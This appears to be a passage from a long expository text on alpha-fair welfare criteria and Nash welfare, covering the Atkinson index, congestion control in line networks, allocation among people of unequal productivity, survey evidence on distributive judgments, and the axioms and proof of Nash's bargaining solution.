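The Atkinson index is the fraction by which the power mean falls short of the average. It is therefore the share of total utility that society could give up without being worse off, if it divided the rest equally. At α = 1, the definition rearranges to

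geometric mean = average utility × (1 − Atkinson index)

For utilities of (4, 1), the average is 2.5 and the geometric mean is √(4 × 1) = 2, so the Atkinson index at α = 1 is 1 − 2/2.5 = 0.2. For the same utilities, the index is 0.1 at α = 1/2 and 0.36 at α = 2.

Maximising Nash welfare therefore means maximising average utility after a deduction for inequality. The deduction is never large enough to justify harming the better-off person for the sake of equality alone. Reducing (4, 1) to (1, 1) lowers the inequality index from 0.2 to 0, but it also lowers the average from 2.5 to 1, so the geometric mean falls from 2 to 1.

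Philosophers discuss similar functions under the name prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian typically scores each person's utility with an increasing function that flattens out, then adds up the scores. Every member of the family with α above 0 fits this description.

Prioritarianism and a concern with equality have different motivations. Chen and Hooker, citing the philosopher Derek Parfit, object that a measure of inequality can value a transfer among millionaires as highly as one that helps the very poor. When α is above 0, the alpha-fair scores avoid this for transfers of the same size, because a given amount adds less to the score when it goes to a millionaire than when it goes to a poor person. For transfers of the same proportion, the comparison depends on α. At α = 1, levelling fortunes of 4 million and 1 million raises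 the sum of logs by as much as levelling holdings of 4 and 1. At larger values of α, levelling the poorer pair raises the score more.

Economists also use this formula to describe how much a single person dislikes risk, and Atkinson built on that work. Bertsimas and colleagues warn against confusing the two uses. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their money. A utilitarian who adds up these utilities ranks distributions of money as the α = 1/2 criterion would, because an extra pound adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one. A prioritarian gives the worse off extra weight even after the utilities account for this.

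### A network with one long route

On a single link, every α above 0 gives users with equal weights equal rates. The value of α matters when some users need more resources than others to reach the same utility. Engineers often study this with a line network, a chain of L links that each have capacity 1. One long data flow crosses every link, and each link also carries a short flow of its own.

If the long flow has rate x, each short flow has 1 − x. Moving a little capacity to the long flow raises the score at the rate 1/x^α, and lowers it at the rate L/(1 − x)^α because all the short flows lose. These are equal when (1 − x)/x = L^(1/α), which gives

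x = 1/(1 + L^(1/α))

With two links and α = 1, the long flow gets 1/3, as in Massoulié's example. With four links, the total throughput is 4(1 − x) + x, or 4 − 3x:

| α | Long flow | Each short flow | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 0.059 | 0.941 | 3.82 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 3.40 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 2.76 |
| 16 | 0.478 | 0.522 | 2.57 |
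| limit as α → ∞ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.50 |

The long flow uses four units of capacity for every unit of data it delivers. At α = 1 it uses 0.8 units of capacity in total, the same as each short flow. The utilitarian criterion gives it nothing, and the egalitarian criterion gives it the same rate as the others, which makes the total rate 37.5% lower than the utilitarian total. The table is also consistent with the bound from Marašević and colleagues. For five flows, the bound guarantees rates within 10% of the egalitarian ones from about α = 16, where the actual gap is a little over 4%.

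*A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control* (Wang, 2005) lists TCP Reno, long a standard method for controlling Internet sending rates, at about α = 2 and TCP Vegas at α = 1. When utility u is a data rate, 1/u is the time to send one unit of data, so the best allocation at α = 2 minimises the sum of these times.

Mo and Walrand showed that computers can reach an α-fair allocation without any explicit signal from the network. Each computer estimates how many of its own packets are waiting in queues and adjusts its sending until that number reaches a target. If every computer has the same fixed target, the rates are proportionally fair. Each computer's rate then equals its target divided by the queueing delay on its route, so the delay acts as a price, as in Kelly's scheme. For α above 1, the target has to rise as the rate falls, so that slow connections keep more packets waiting and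 get a larger share.

Mo and Walrand tested the fixed-target version in a simulation of five connections that shared a bottleneck but had different travel times. The fastest connection delivered about 1.3 times as much as the slowest, compared with 3.1 times under TCP Reno. They thought the version for larger α was mainly of theoretical interest because the variable queues are hard to manage.

### Whether a larger alpha always lowers the total

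In the line network, total throughput falls steadily as α rises. Total utility also falls steadily whenever two people share a convex utility set, because their best allocations lie along a single frontier and raising α moves the choice along it, away from the point with the largest total. Many engineers assumed that this pattern was general. Wang stated it as a conjecture and proved it for networks in which every link has its own short flow and there is either one long flow or two long flows that cross the same number of links.

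The conjecture is false in general. Ao Tang, Jiantao Wang and Steven Low published the first counterexample in *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control* (2006), and Wang's thesis explains how it works. Five links form a chain. The first two have a capacity of 10 and the other three have a capacity of 1,000. Each link carries one short flow, and there are two long flows:

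- Flow P crosses links 1 and 2, which are both scarce.
- Flow Q crosses links 2, 3, 4 and 5, of which only link 2 is scarce.

The short flows use whatever capacity remains, so the total throughput is 3,020 − p − 3q, where p and q are the rates of the long flows P and Q. Each unit given to P displaces two units of short traffic, for a net loss of one, and each unit given to Q displaces four, for a net loss of three.

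| α | Flow P | Flow Q | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 3.73 | 3,006.32 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 3.45 | 3,006.55 |
| limit as α → ∞ | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3,006.67 |

Wang points out that a larger α helps the flows with the highest total price along their route, where a link's price measures how congested it is. Engineers usually expect it to help the flows that cross the most links. Q crosses more links than P, but three of them have so much capacity that their prices are close to zero. P has the higher total price because both of its links are congested. As α rises, P takes capacity on link 2 from Q, and Q's lower rate leaves more room for the short flows on the three large links. Those gains outweigh the losses from P's growth.

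The utilitarian allocation, at α = 0, has the largest total by definition, so the total cannot rise over the whole range of α. In this network it falls until α is about 0.95 and rises after that. Wang states a theorem that the turning point can be arbitrarily close to zero in a suitably chosen network. Since real networks have many more flows than congested links, Wang suspects that the conjecture may fail more often than it holds. However, the total in the example rises by only about 0.35 out of 3,006 between α = 1 and the egalitarian limit, and Wang did not know whether much larger reversals exist. The example refutes the general rule, but gives little reason to expect the egalitarian allocation to deliver noticeably more than the proportionally fair one.

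Adding capacity can also reduce total throughput, because these criteria do not maximise it when α is above 0. Wang describes a ten-link network in which the egalitarian allocation delivers 55 units in total, and adding 2 units of capacity to every link reduces this to 54. If all capacities grow by the same percentage, though, the total always grows by that percentage too, because every feasible list of rates is multiplied by the same number and the criteria are indifferent to a common change of units.

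### Whether anything fixes the value of alpha

Chen and Hooker accept that α measures the trade-off between the total and the position of the worse off. But they object that it has no meaning outside the formula, so a planner has no obvious way to choose a value for a hospital or a power grid. They prefer a parameter in the same units as utility. It sets how far above the lowest utility a person can be and still count as disadvantaged and receive priority. A planner can discuss that distance in, say, years of life.

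Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, make the same complaint. They describe the usual practice as trial and error, in which analysts try several values of α, compute an index of inequality for each result, and check whether they like the balance. They propose maximising the total subject to a limit on how unequal the utilities may be. Tightening the limit removes options, so it can never raise the total, and the total never behaves as it does in the five-link network. The effect of the parameter is therefore more predictable, but somebody still has to choose how strict the limit should be. The limit can also rule out an allocation that everyone prefers. At its strictest it requires equal utilities, so it would select (3, 3) over (4, 5), whereas every member of the alpha-fair family would select (4,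 5).

One reply to the complaint is that the exchange rate gives α a meaning. A planner can ask how many small units a person should give up so that someone with a quarter as much can gain one. An answer of 4 implies α = 1, and an answer of 8 implies α = 1.5. But people may not answer consistently. Someone who says 4 for a fourfold gap should say 10 for a tenfold gap, and if they say 3 instead, no single value of α describes their view.

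Bertsimas and colleagues suggest choosing α by calculating, for each value, what share of total utility could be lost in the worst case and how low the smallest utility could fall. A manager can then choose an acceptable trade-off. The researchers recommend choosing α once, as a long-term policy. In their case study of air traffic control, where bad weather forces regulators to reassign landing slots, competing airlines would be unlikely to accept a trade-off that changed with the data from each incident.

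In support of α = 1, Massoulié cites Kelly's payment scheme and Nash's bargaining theory, and adds an argument about networks in which users arrive, transfer a file and leave. If the traffic is within the network's capacity, every α above 0 keeps the number of waiting users from growing without limit, so stability is no reason to prefer one of these values over another. But engineers would also like the long-run number of users to depend only on the average file size, since they seldom know the full distribution of sizes. Massoulié constructed a slightly modified version of proportional fairness that has this property exactly. By an approximate calculation, it gives nearly the same rates as proportional fairness when there are many users.

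Chen and Hooker doubt that Nash's bargaining theory settles what is fair. Its axioms allow each person's utility scale to change independently of everyone else's, which they think rules out the comparisons between people needed to judge fairness.

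## Who gains when people use a resource unequally well

Two patients can benefit very differently from the same dose of a drug, and two farmers can get different harvests from the same amount of water. Cases like these make it easiest to see what α means in practice. Suppose people can split one unit of a resource in any proportions, and person i turns a share xᵢ into utility aᵢxᵢ. In *Fair Distribution*, Moulin calls a factor like aᵢ the person's productivity in generating utility. It could be the milligrams of a vitamin that a body absorbs from each gram of food, or the bushels a farmer grows per acre.

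### Shares of a single resource

If person i receives a small extra amount d of the resource, their utility rises by aᵢd. Under the alpha-fair criterion, each unit of that gain counts for 1/uᵢ^α, so the total score rises by

aᵢd/(aᵢxᵢ)^α = aᵢ^(1−α) × xᵢ^(−α) × d

At the best allocation this figure must be the same for everyone, because otherwise moving some of the resource from one person to another would raise the score. Solving for xᵢ shows that each person's share is proportional to

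aᵢ^((1−α)/α)

When α is below 1, the exponent is positive, so more productive people get larger shares. When α is above 1, it is negative, so less productive people get larger shares. When α = 1, it is zero, so everyone gets the same share, whatever their productivity.

The table shows the result for two people with productivities of 4 and 1.

| Criterion | Shares | Utilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
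| Utilitarian (α = 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| α = 1/2 | (0.8, 0.2) | (3.2, 0.2) | 3.4 |
| Nash welfare (α = 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| α = 2 | (1/3, 2/3) | (1.33, 0.67) | 2 |
| Egalitarian (limit as α → ∞) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.6 |

Nash welfare gives equal shares here because a 1% larger share always means 1% more utility. Higher productivity multiplies both the gain and the utility it is measured against by the same factor. This is why Cara and Dev each got three hours on the workshop machine, although Cara worked twice as fast. Similarly, a mobile network that maximises the sum of log data rates gives phones equal time when their signals are steady.

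Equal shares give utilities in the ratio 4 to 1. In general, utilities are proportional to aᵢ^(1/α), so the more productive person is better off at every finite α, even when they receive less of the resource.

The value of α also determines who gains when one person becomes more productive. Suppose the first person's productivity doubles from 4 to 8. At α = 1/2, their share rises to 0.89 and the second person's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.11. Under Nash welfare, the shares don't change, so the first person's utility doubles and the second person's stays at 0.5. At α = 2, the first person gives up some of the resource, but their utility still rises from 1.33 to 2.09, while the second person's rises from 0.67 to 0.74. Under the egalitarian criterion, both utilities rise from 0.8 to 0.89.

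### When extra units are worth less

Most utilities don't rise in a straight line. A second blanket is worth less than the first, and a tenth may be worth nothing. For a utility function uᵢ, Nash welfare is largest when the slope of log uᵢ, which is uᵢ′(xᵢ)/uᵢ(xᵢ), is the same for everyone. Multiplying this slope by xᵢ gives

xᵢuᵢ′(xᵢ)/uᵢ(xᵢ)

which is the elasticity of the person's utility, or roughly the percentage by which it rises when their share grows by 1%. Since the slopes are equal, **each person's share is proportional to their elasticity**. This holds as long as everyone receives something, and the elasticity is the one at the share the person ends up with. In the straight-line case every elasticity is 1, so the shares are equal.

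Moulin sets an exercise in which two people with different utilities for money divide $100. These are the answers for three pairs of utility functions, with the first person's amount listed first:

| Utilities of the two people | Utilitarian | Nash welfare | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x and 2√x | $20, $80 | $50, $50 | $80, $20 |
| x^(2/3) and x^(1/3) | $96.53, $3.47 | $66.67, $33.33 | $9.51, $90.49 |
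| x and 100x/(100 + x) | $100, $0 | $58.58, $41.42 | $38.20, $61.80 |

In the first pair, the second person gets twice as much utility as the first from any amount of money, but maximizing Nash welfare splits the money equally because both elasticities are 1/2. In the second pair, the elasticities are 2/3 and 1/3, so the money is split in that ratio.

In the last pair, no amount of money can raise the second person's utility above 100. Their elasticity starts at 1 and falls as they receive more, reaching 0.71 at $41.42. If the two had $1,000 to divide, maximising Nash welfare would give this person 23% of it. The egalitarian criterion would give them 91%, because the two utilities are equal only when the first person has about $90. Nash welfare therefore favours people whose utility keeps growing over those who are soon content, even if the latter end up with lower utility.

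People can also differ in how much they need before a resource benefits them. Suppose two people divide $100, and one must spend $20 on a wheelchair ramp before any of the money is useful. With x dollars, that person's utility is x − 20 when x is above 20, and the other's is x. Maximizing Nash welfare gives the first person $60 and the second $40, which covers the ramp and splits the remaining $80 equally. This rule fully compensates for a disability that acts as a fixed cost, but it gives no extra money to someone whose disability makes every dollar a quarter as useful.

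A head start reduces a person's share. If one of two people already has $20 and both have the same utility function for their total money, Nash welfare gives that person $40 of a further $100 and the other $60, so both end up with $60. Moulin credits John Stuart Mill with observing that the utilitarian and egalitarian criteria also agree in such cases, provided each extra dollar is worth less than the last. The criteria disagree when people differ in how well they use a resource, not just in how much of it they already have.

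### One treatment and three patients

Many decisions are all or nothing. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) describes a triage problem in which each patient can expect some number of quality-adjusted life years (years of life, weighted by health) without treatment and more with it. For choosing a fixed number of people in problems of this form, *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) gives the alpha-fair rule, which is to select the people whose selection would raise the alpha-fair score the most. At α = 1, the increase is the logarithm of a person's utility if selected minus its logarithm if not, so the rule picks the people with the largest percentage gains.

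Suppose there is one treatment and three patients:

| Patient | Years without treatment | Years with treatment | Gain in years | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 10 | 15 | 5 | 50% |
| Yusuf | 2 | 5 | 3 | 150% |
| Zoe | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |

The utilitarian criterion selects Xavier, who gains the most years. The egalitarian criterion selects Zoe, who has the least to begin with. Nash welfare selects Yusuf, who has the largest percentage gain. Quadrupling a patient's years both with and without treatment would leave the percentage gain unchanged, so being uniformly more productive still brings no priority. Being badly off raises the percentage gain from a given benefit, but a small enough benefit can cancel that advantage, as it does for Zoe.

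### Dividing grapefruit and avocados

*On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) tested these criteria against people's judgments. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who answered an extra question at the end of their entrance exam. It described a shipment of 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados to be divided between Jones and Smith, who cared about the fruit only as a source of a fictional "vitamin F". Jones's body derived 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's derived 50 milligrams from each piece of either fruit. Respondents had five minutes to mark the most just of five divisions, each listed with the amount of vitamin F that each man would receive.

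One option was to split both fruits equally. The other four gave Smith all the avocados, which are useless to Jones, and gave Jones 6, 8, 9 or 12 of the grapefruit. If Jones gets 8 grapefruit and Smith gets 4, each man gets 800 milligrams, which is the egalitarian answer.

Nash welfare gives Jones all 12 grapefruit. If Jones receives g grapefruit, he gets 100g milligrams and Smith gets 50 × (24 − g), so the product is 5,000 × g × (24 − g), which is largest at g = 12. Jones then has 1,200 milligrams and Smith has 600. Each man has 12 pieces of fruit that he can use, so this is the equal-shares rule again. The utilitarian criterion also gives Jones every grapefruit, because he gets more from each one, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two criteria.

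Other respondents saw versions in which Smith's body derived only 20 milligrams or 9.1 milligrams from each fruit. Lowering this number multiplies Smith's utility by a constant, so the Nash answer still gives Jones 12 grapefruit, but the egalitarian answer gives him 4 and then 2. Two further versions replaced needs with tastes and put both men in the same tax bracket. Jones detested avocados but would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit, while Smith liked both equally and would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either, or $0.20 in the last version.

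| Version | Respondents | Both fruits split equally | Equal benefit (egalitarian) | All grapefruit to Jones (Nash and utilitarian) | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs, Smith at 50 mg | 163 | 8% | 82% | 2% | 8% |
| Needs, Smith at 20 mg | 146 | 4% | 82% | 3% | 11% |
| Needs, Smith at 9.1 mg | 52 | 17% | 38% | 12% | 33% |
| Tastes, Smith at $0.50 | 122 | 9% | 28% | 35% | 28% |
| Tastes, Smith at $0.20 | 102 | 12% | 6% | 47% | 35% |

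When health was at stake, almost nobody chose the Nash answer. People compensated Smith for his poor metabolism, and when it got worse they took grapefruit away from Jones to make up for it. In the most extreme version, full compensation would have left both men with only about 200 milligrams. Most respondents rejected it, and 27% gave each man 6 grapefruit, an equal split of the only fruit both could use.

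When the grapefruit were for pleasure, giving Jones all of them was the most popular option, and it became more popular when Smith's enthusiasm dropped. Nash welfare predicts no change, since only the scale of Smith's utility differs. The shift looks utilitarian, but not consistently, because the share of respondents giving Jones at least 8 grapefruit fell from 87% to 75%.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also found that people considered more than the utilities. In another version about needs, each grapefruit contained only vitamin F and each avocado only vitamin G. Jones needed F, but his body used half a milligram of G to absorb each milligram of F, and Smith needed only G. The utility set was the same as in the first version, so any criterion based only on utilities must give the same result in both. Among 110 respondents, support for 800 units each fell from 82% to 37%, and support for 1,200 and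 600 rose from 2% to 38%. The list of options mistakenly left out one of the originals, but only 8% had chosen it before.

One plausible explanation is that people focus on the fruit both men want. The Nash answer gives Jones every grapefruit in the first version, but in this one it splits the avocados 6 and 6, which looks much fairer. If so, many people prefer something like equal shares of the contested good, which makes them appear to support Nash welfare in some problems and oppose it in others.

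These judgments are hypothetical, and showing the vitamin totals may have drawn attention to the option that made the totals equal. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also worried that an examination would encourage people to look for a correct answer. But lecture audiences gave similar responses, as did two groups of economists and graduate students, one in the United States and one in Israel, who saw the first version.

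*Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992) reports similar surveys, some with grapefruit alone. Most people wanted to divide in proportion to need, which for a single resource is the egalitarian answer. When the recipients differed in how much they enjoyed the fruit, people who took this into account gave more to the one who enjoyed it more. These choices correspond to a high α for needs and an α below 1 for pleasures. Neither group favoured equal shares, which fall between the two.

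### For and against equal shares

One defence of equal shares starts from people's claims on the resource. Moulin points out that a right to vote doesn't depend on how wisely someone votes, and a right to schooling doesn't depend on intelligence. If two people have an equal claim to a stream, an inheritance or a public beach, how much each gets out of it seems to be their own business. In this view, a person with a productivity of 4 who does well with half takes nothing from the other person.

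Equal shares also require no information about productivity, which people may have reasons to misreport. Under the egalitarian criterion, the first person in the (4, 1) example could raise their share from 0.2 to 0.5 by claiming a productivity of 1. At α = 1/2, the second person could make the same gain by claiming a productivity of 4. Neither claim would change the shares under Nash welfare.

The main objection is that people often can't help being unproductive. Under Moulin's principle of compensation, involuntary differences justify unequal shares of a resource. A pregnant woman needs more food than an elderly man to be equally well nourished, and a sick person needs more medical care than a healthy one. Equal rations don't account for these differences. The case for equal shares is also weakest when people value a resource only for its effects. People take pills for their health, so it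 is unclear why they should get equal numbers of pills instead of equal health.

However, full compensation greatly reduces total utility when one person can hardly use the resource. With productivities of 4 and 0.01, equal shares give utilities of 2 and 0.005. The egalitarian criterion gives more than 99% of the resource to the second person, and both end up with about 0.01. The first person loses almost all their utility, while the second gains only about 0.005. The responses to the 9.1-milligram version suggest that many people would stop compensating well before that point. This is a good reason to reject the egalitarian limit in extreme cases, but it doesn't justify equal shares in moderate ones. If one person needs twice as much medicine as another, with productivities of 1 and 2, full compensation lowers total utility only from 1.5 to 1.33, and partial compensation at α = 2 lowers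 it to 1.41.

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2010), in *A common ground for resource and welfare egalitarianism*, propose a minimum standard called priority, under which nobody may have both less of the resource and a worse outcome than somebody else. The less able must therefore get at least as much of the resource as the more able, but not so much that they overtake them in outcome. When utilities are straight lines starting at zero, alpha-fair allocations meet this standard for α of 1 or more and fail it below 1, so Nash welfare (α = 1) only just passes. Nash welfare can fail when utilities are curved, as in Moulin's exercise, where the person whose utility is x^(1/3) receives $33.33 and a utility of 3.2, while the other receives $66.67 and a utility of 16.4.

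Moreno-Ternero and Roemer add two more requirements. When newcomers arrive or the amount to be divided changes, everyone's share must move in the same direction. And if the amount turns out to be larger than first thought, dividing the extra on top of the first division must give the same result as dividing the whole amount at once. They prove that only two rules meet all three requirements. One gives everyone equal amounts of the resource, and the other makes outcomes as equal as possible. The theorem therefore supports equal shares but not maximising the product of utilities, which leads to equal shares only in some cases. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer also assume that outcomes are comparable between people, as life expectancy is. A defender of Nash welfare could reply that comparing 3.2 with 16.4 means nothing if the two utilities measure private tastes.

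The opposite complaint is that equal shares waste the resource on people who use it poorly. In the (4, 1) example, equal shares give up 1.5 of the 4 units of utility available. How much this loss matters depends on who benefits from the productivity. Moulin notes that the case for feeding soldiers better in a besieged town is that they protect everyone else. Productivity of this kind also affects other people's utilities, so it doesn't cancel out of the Nash product.

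In Moulin's version of an old story about a flute, a child who plays gets some pleasure from playing, and all the children enjoy the music according to how well it is played. Suppose there are two children, whose playing has quality 4 and 1, and the pleasure of playing is worth 1 to each. If the better player has the flute for a fraction t of the time, that child's utility is 1 + 4t and the other's is 2 + 2t. Both utilities are largest when the better player always has the flute, so Nash welfare and every other criterion in the family favour that allocation.

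When people can share what they produce, Nash welfare can even leave the productive person worse off than the unproductive one. In an example that Moulin traces to the economist James Mirrlees, two people each have 20 hours to divide between growing corn and leisure, and each person's utility is the smaller of their corn and their leisure. If both grow one unit an hour, each works for 10 hours and has a utility of 10. Then the first person becomes able to grow two units an hour:

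| Criterion | Utility of the talented person | Utility of the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 10 | 10 |
| Utilitarian | 6.7 | 20 |
| Nash welfare | 10 | 15 |
| Egalitarian | 12 | 12 |

Moulin calls the utilitarian result slavery of the talented, and the Nash result a milder form of it. Under Nash welfare, the talented person gains nothing from the new skill, and works 10 hours while the other works 5. Each hour of leisure the talented person takes now means two fewer units of corn, so each unit of their utility uses up more of what the pair can produce. Feasible utilities satisfy 3u₁ + 2u₂ = 60, and Nash welfare divides the 60 equally, which gives the talented person 10 units of utility and the other person 15. The same equal division let the first person in the (4, 1) example keep the whole benefit of a higher productivity, but here the 60 units include the talented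 person's own working time. Someone who thinks people are entitled to what their own labour produces would object to pooling that time.

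## The axioms behind the product, and what must be comparable between people

Because Nash welfare ignores the scale of each person's utility, it gives equal shares to people who use a resource unequally well. Nash made this one of four conditions in his theory of bargaining and proved that only the product meets them all. The case for the product depends on these conditions, and critics dispute two of them.

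### Nash's four conditions

A bargaining problem consists of a utility set for two people and the pair of utilities they get if they fail to agree. Nash assumed that the set is compact, and also convex, because two people can always agree to use a lottery. A solution is a rule that selects one pair from every such set. *Bargaining*, a set of university lecture notes, states the four conditions separately:

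- Pareto optimality: the rule never selects a pair if another feasible pair is better for one person and no worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people's utilities always gives another feasible pair, and both get the same utility from disagreement, the rule gives them equal utilities.
- Invariance: if one person's utilities are all multiplied by a positive number, or all raised by a constant, the selected pair changes in the same way and no other.
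- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the selected pair and the disagreement pair remain, the rule still selects the same pair.

Nash numbered only three of these as assumptions, because invariance followed from how he measured utility. A person's choices between gambles determine their utility function only up to a multiplier and a constant. Setting the utility of disagreement to zero fixes the constant, but the multiplier remains arbitrary.

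Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. He defended independence by imagining two people who would agree on a certain bargain if many were possible. They should be willing to agree in advance to rule out some of the others, and doing so shouldn't change which bargain they choose.

Each condition is needed, because without it at least one other rule would qualify:

| Condition dropped | A rule that meets the other three |
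|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Both people always get their disagreement utilities |
| Symmetry | Maximise a weighted product, such as u₁² × u₂ |
| Invariance | The egalitarian criterion, applied to gains over disagreement |
| Independence | The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, described below |

### The proof

The barter between Bill and Jack in Nash's paper illustrates the proof. The product of their gains is largest at (12, 5). Other corners of their utility set include (14, 4) and (6, 7).

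1. Divide all of Bill's utilities by 12 and all of Jack's by 5. The point with the largest product moves to (1, 1), and the other two corners move to about (1.17, 0.8) and (0.5, 1.4). By invariance, solving the rescaled problem also solves the original.

2. Show that no rescaled pair adds up to more than 2. Each rescaled utility is the ratio of a person's utility to what they get at (12, 5), so this is the proportional fairness test, which the point with the largest product always passes when the set is convex. The other two corners, for example, add up to 1.97 and 1.9.

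3. Enclose the set in a symmetric one. Every feasible pair lies on or below the line v₁ + v₂ = 2, so Nash drew a large square with one side along that line, centred on (1, 1), that contains the whole set. Swapping the two utilities of any point in the square gives another point in the square.

4. Solve the problem in which every point of the square is feasible. Pareto optimality requires a point on the side along the line, and symmetry requires equal utilities. Only (1, 1) meets both requirements.

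5. Remove every point that Bill and Jack couldn't actually reach. The point (1, 1) is still available, so by independence it is still the solution.

6. Undo the rescaling, which gives (12, 5).

The argument also works for n people, with a sum of n in place of 2.

After the rescaling, symmetry determines the answer to every problem, including those in which the two people don't seem to be in the same position. de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, objects that this makes the condition hard to interpret. In one of his examples, two people who care only about expected money divide $4, and $2 each is the obvious answer. In another, the options run from $16 for the first person alone to $4 for the second alone, with compromises in between, such as $4 for the first and $2 for the second. Measuring the first person's money in units of $4 makes the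 utility sets of the two problems identical. Nash's solution to the second problem is therefore a coin flip between the $16 and the $4, although nothing about the two people's positions looks symmetric.

De Clippel reformulated Nash's theorem in terms of lotteries over actual goods, so that symmetry applies to people's circumstances rather than their utility numbers. The main added condition is that preferences about unavailable goods must not affect the agreement. With this condition, Nash's solution follows without assuming that only the utility set matters.

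### From a bargain to a ranking

Nash's theorem selects one point from a set. Nakamura and Kaneko wanted a ranking for a whole society, so their function scores every alternative x by the product of people's gains over the origin o, the shared bad state that takes the place of disagreement:

(u₁(x) − u₁(o)) × … × (uₙ(x) − uₙ(o))

Moulin calls the key condition for rankings independence of individual scales. It requires that the ranking of two utility lists stay the same when each person's utilities in both lists are multiplied by a positive number, which can differ from person to person. Every member of the alpha-fair family meets the weaker condition that a common change of units not affect the ranking, but only α = 1, which ranks by the product, meets the stronger one. Moulin notes that the stronger condition singles out the product even among criteria that are not sums of separate terms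 for each person.

Suppose that a ranking treats people alike, so that (8, 2) and (2, 8) are equally good, and that it puts (8, 2) above (4, 4). Halving the first person's utilities and doubling the second's turns these two lists into (4, 4) and (2, 8). This rescaling must not change the order, so (4, 4) ranks above (2, 8). But (2, 8) is as good as (8, 2), so (4, 4) also ranks above (8, 2), a contradiction. The same thing happens if the ranking puts (8, 2) below (4, 4), so the two lists must be equally good.

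Any two people's utilities can be replaced in this way by another pair with the same product without changing how the list ranks. Repeating this turns any list into one where everyone has the geometric mean of the original utilities. If more utility is always better, the list with the higher geometric mean ranks higher, which is the same order as ranking by the product.

The same argument gives the utilitarian criterion if addition replaces multiplication. Suppose that adding a separate constant to each person's utilities never changes the ranking. Taking 3 from the first person and giving the second 3 more turns (8, 2) and (5, 5) into (5, 5) and (2, 8), so (8, 2) and (5, 5) must be equally good, and only the total can matter. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out this parallel. For automated decision systems whose choices bring different rewards to different people, *Socially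 Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a theorem like the one for the product.

### What has to be comparable

Suppose someone records the upstream farmer's harvest in tonnes and the downstream farmer's in units of 100 kilograms. Schedule A becomes (10, 10), B becomes (6, 30) and C becomes (4, 40). The sum (the utilitarian criterion) is now largest under C instead of A, and the minimum (the egalitarian criterion) is largest under A instead of C. The product is still largest under B. Anyone would notice this mistake with grain, but nobody can check whether two people's numbers for their enjoyment of music are in the same units.

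| Criterion | What must be comparable between people | Changes of measurement that never affect the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sizes of gains and losses | Adding a different constant to each person's utilities |
| Egalitarian | Levels: who is better off than whom | Any transformation that preserves order, applied to everyone alike |
| Alpha-fair, with α above 0 but not 1 | Ratios of utilities | Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number |
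| Nash welfare | Nothing, but each person needs a meaningful zero | Multiplying each person's utilities by a different number |

*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) associates the utilitarian criterion with utility gains, the minimum with utility levels, and the Atkinson functions with utility ratios. Nash welfare belongs to the last group but needs less comparability between people, because it uses only the ratio between one person's utilities in two outcomes.

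This classification is useful in traffic control, where a planner may not know how much an hour's delay matters to each driver. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) measures each driver's saving relative to a reservation cost. If drivers' costs are not comparable, Nash welfare is the only ranking left. The planner can use any member of the alpha-fair family if a unit of cost means the same for everyone.

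The price of anarchy measures how much welfare is lost when people act selfishly, relative to the best possible. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives a game in which rescaling one player's payoffs changes the price of anarchy when welfare is the sum of payoffs, although the players behave exactly as before. When welfare is the product, the multiplier appears in both the actual and the best possible welfare, so it cancels.

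### The objection to independence

Cara and Dev each got three hours on the workshop machine, which let Cara make 3 items and Dev 1.5. Suppose Dev now has materials for only 1.5 items. This removes every option that gave him more, but three hours each is still possible, so by independence it remains the solution. Dev now gets the most he could get, while Cara gets half of her maximum.

Some economists think that Dev should lose something here. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote William Thomson, who asked why the compromise shouldn't move against a person when most of the lost options favoured that person. Someone who thinks the division was fair can answer that the lost options gave Dev more than a fair share and he wasn't going to get them anyway.

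Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with a condition called monotonicity. It applies when new options appear, each person's maximum utility stays the same, and, for every utility one person might get, the most the other could get rises or stays the same. The other person should then not end up worse off.

Maximizing the product can violate this. Suppose Eve and Finn can choose lotteries over (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), with Eve's utility listed first. The product is largest at (75, 75). If (100, 70) also becomes possible, the product is largest there, and Finn's utility falls from 75 to 70, even though for any utility Eve might get, Finn could now have at least as much as before, and usually more.

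The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of their own maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible. For Eve and Finn, whose maximums are both 100, it gives 75 each before the new option appears and about 76.9 each afterwards. In the workshop, it originally gives Cara and Dev 3 hours each. When Dev's materials run short, the maximums are 6 items for Cara and 1.5 for Dev, so it gives Cara 4 hours and Dev 2, and both reach two thirds of their maximum.

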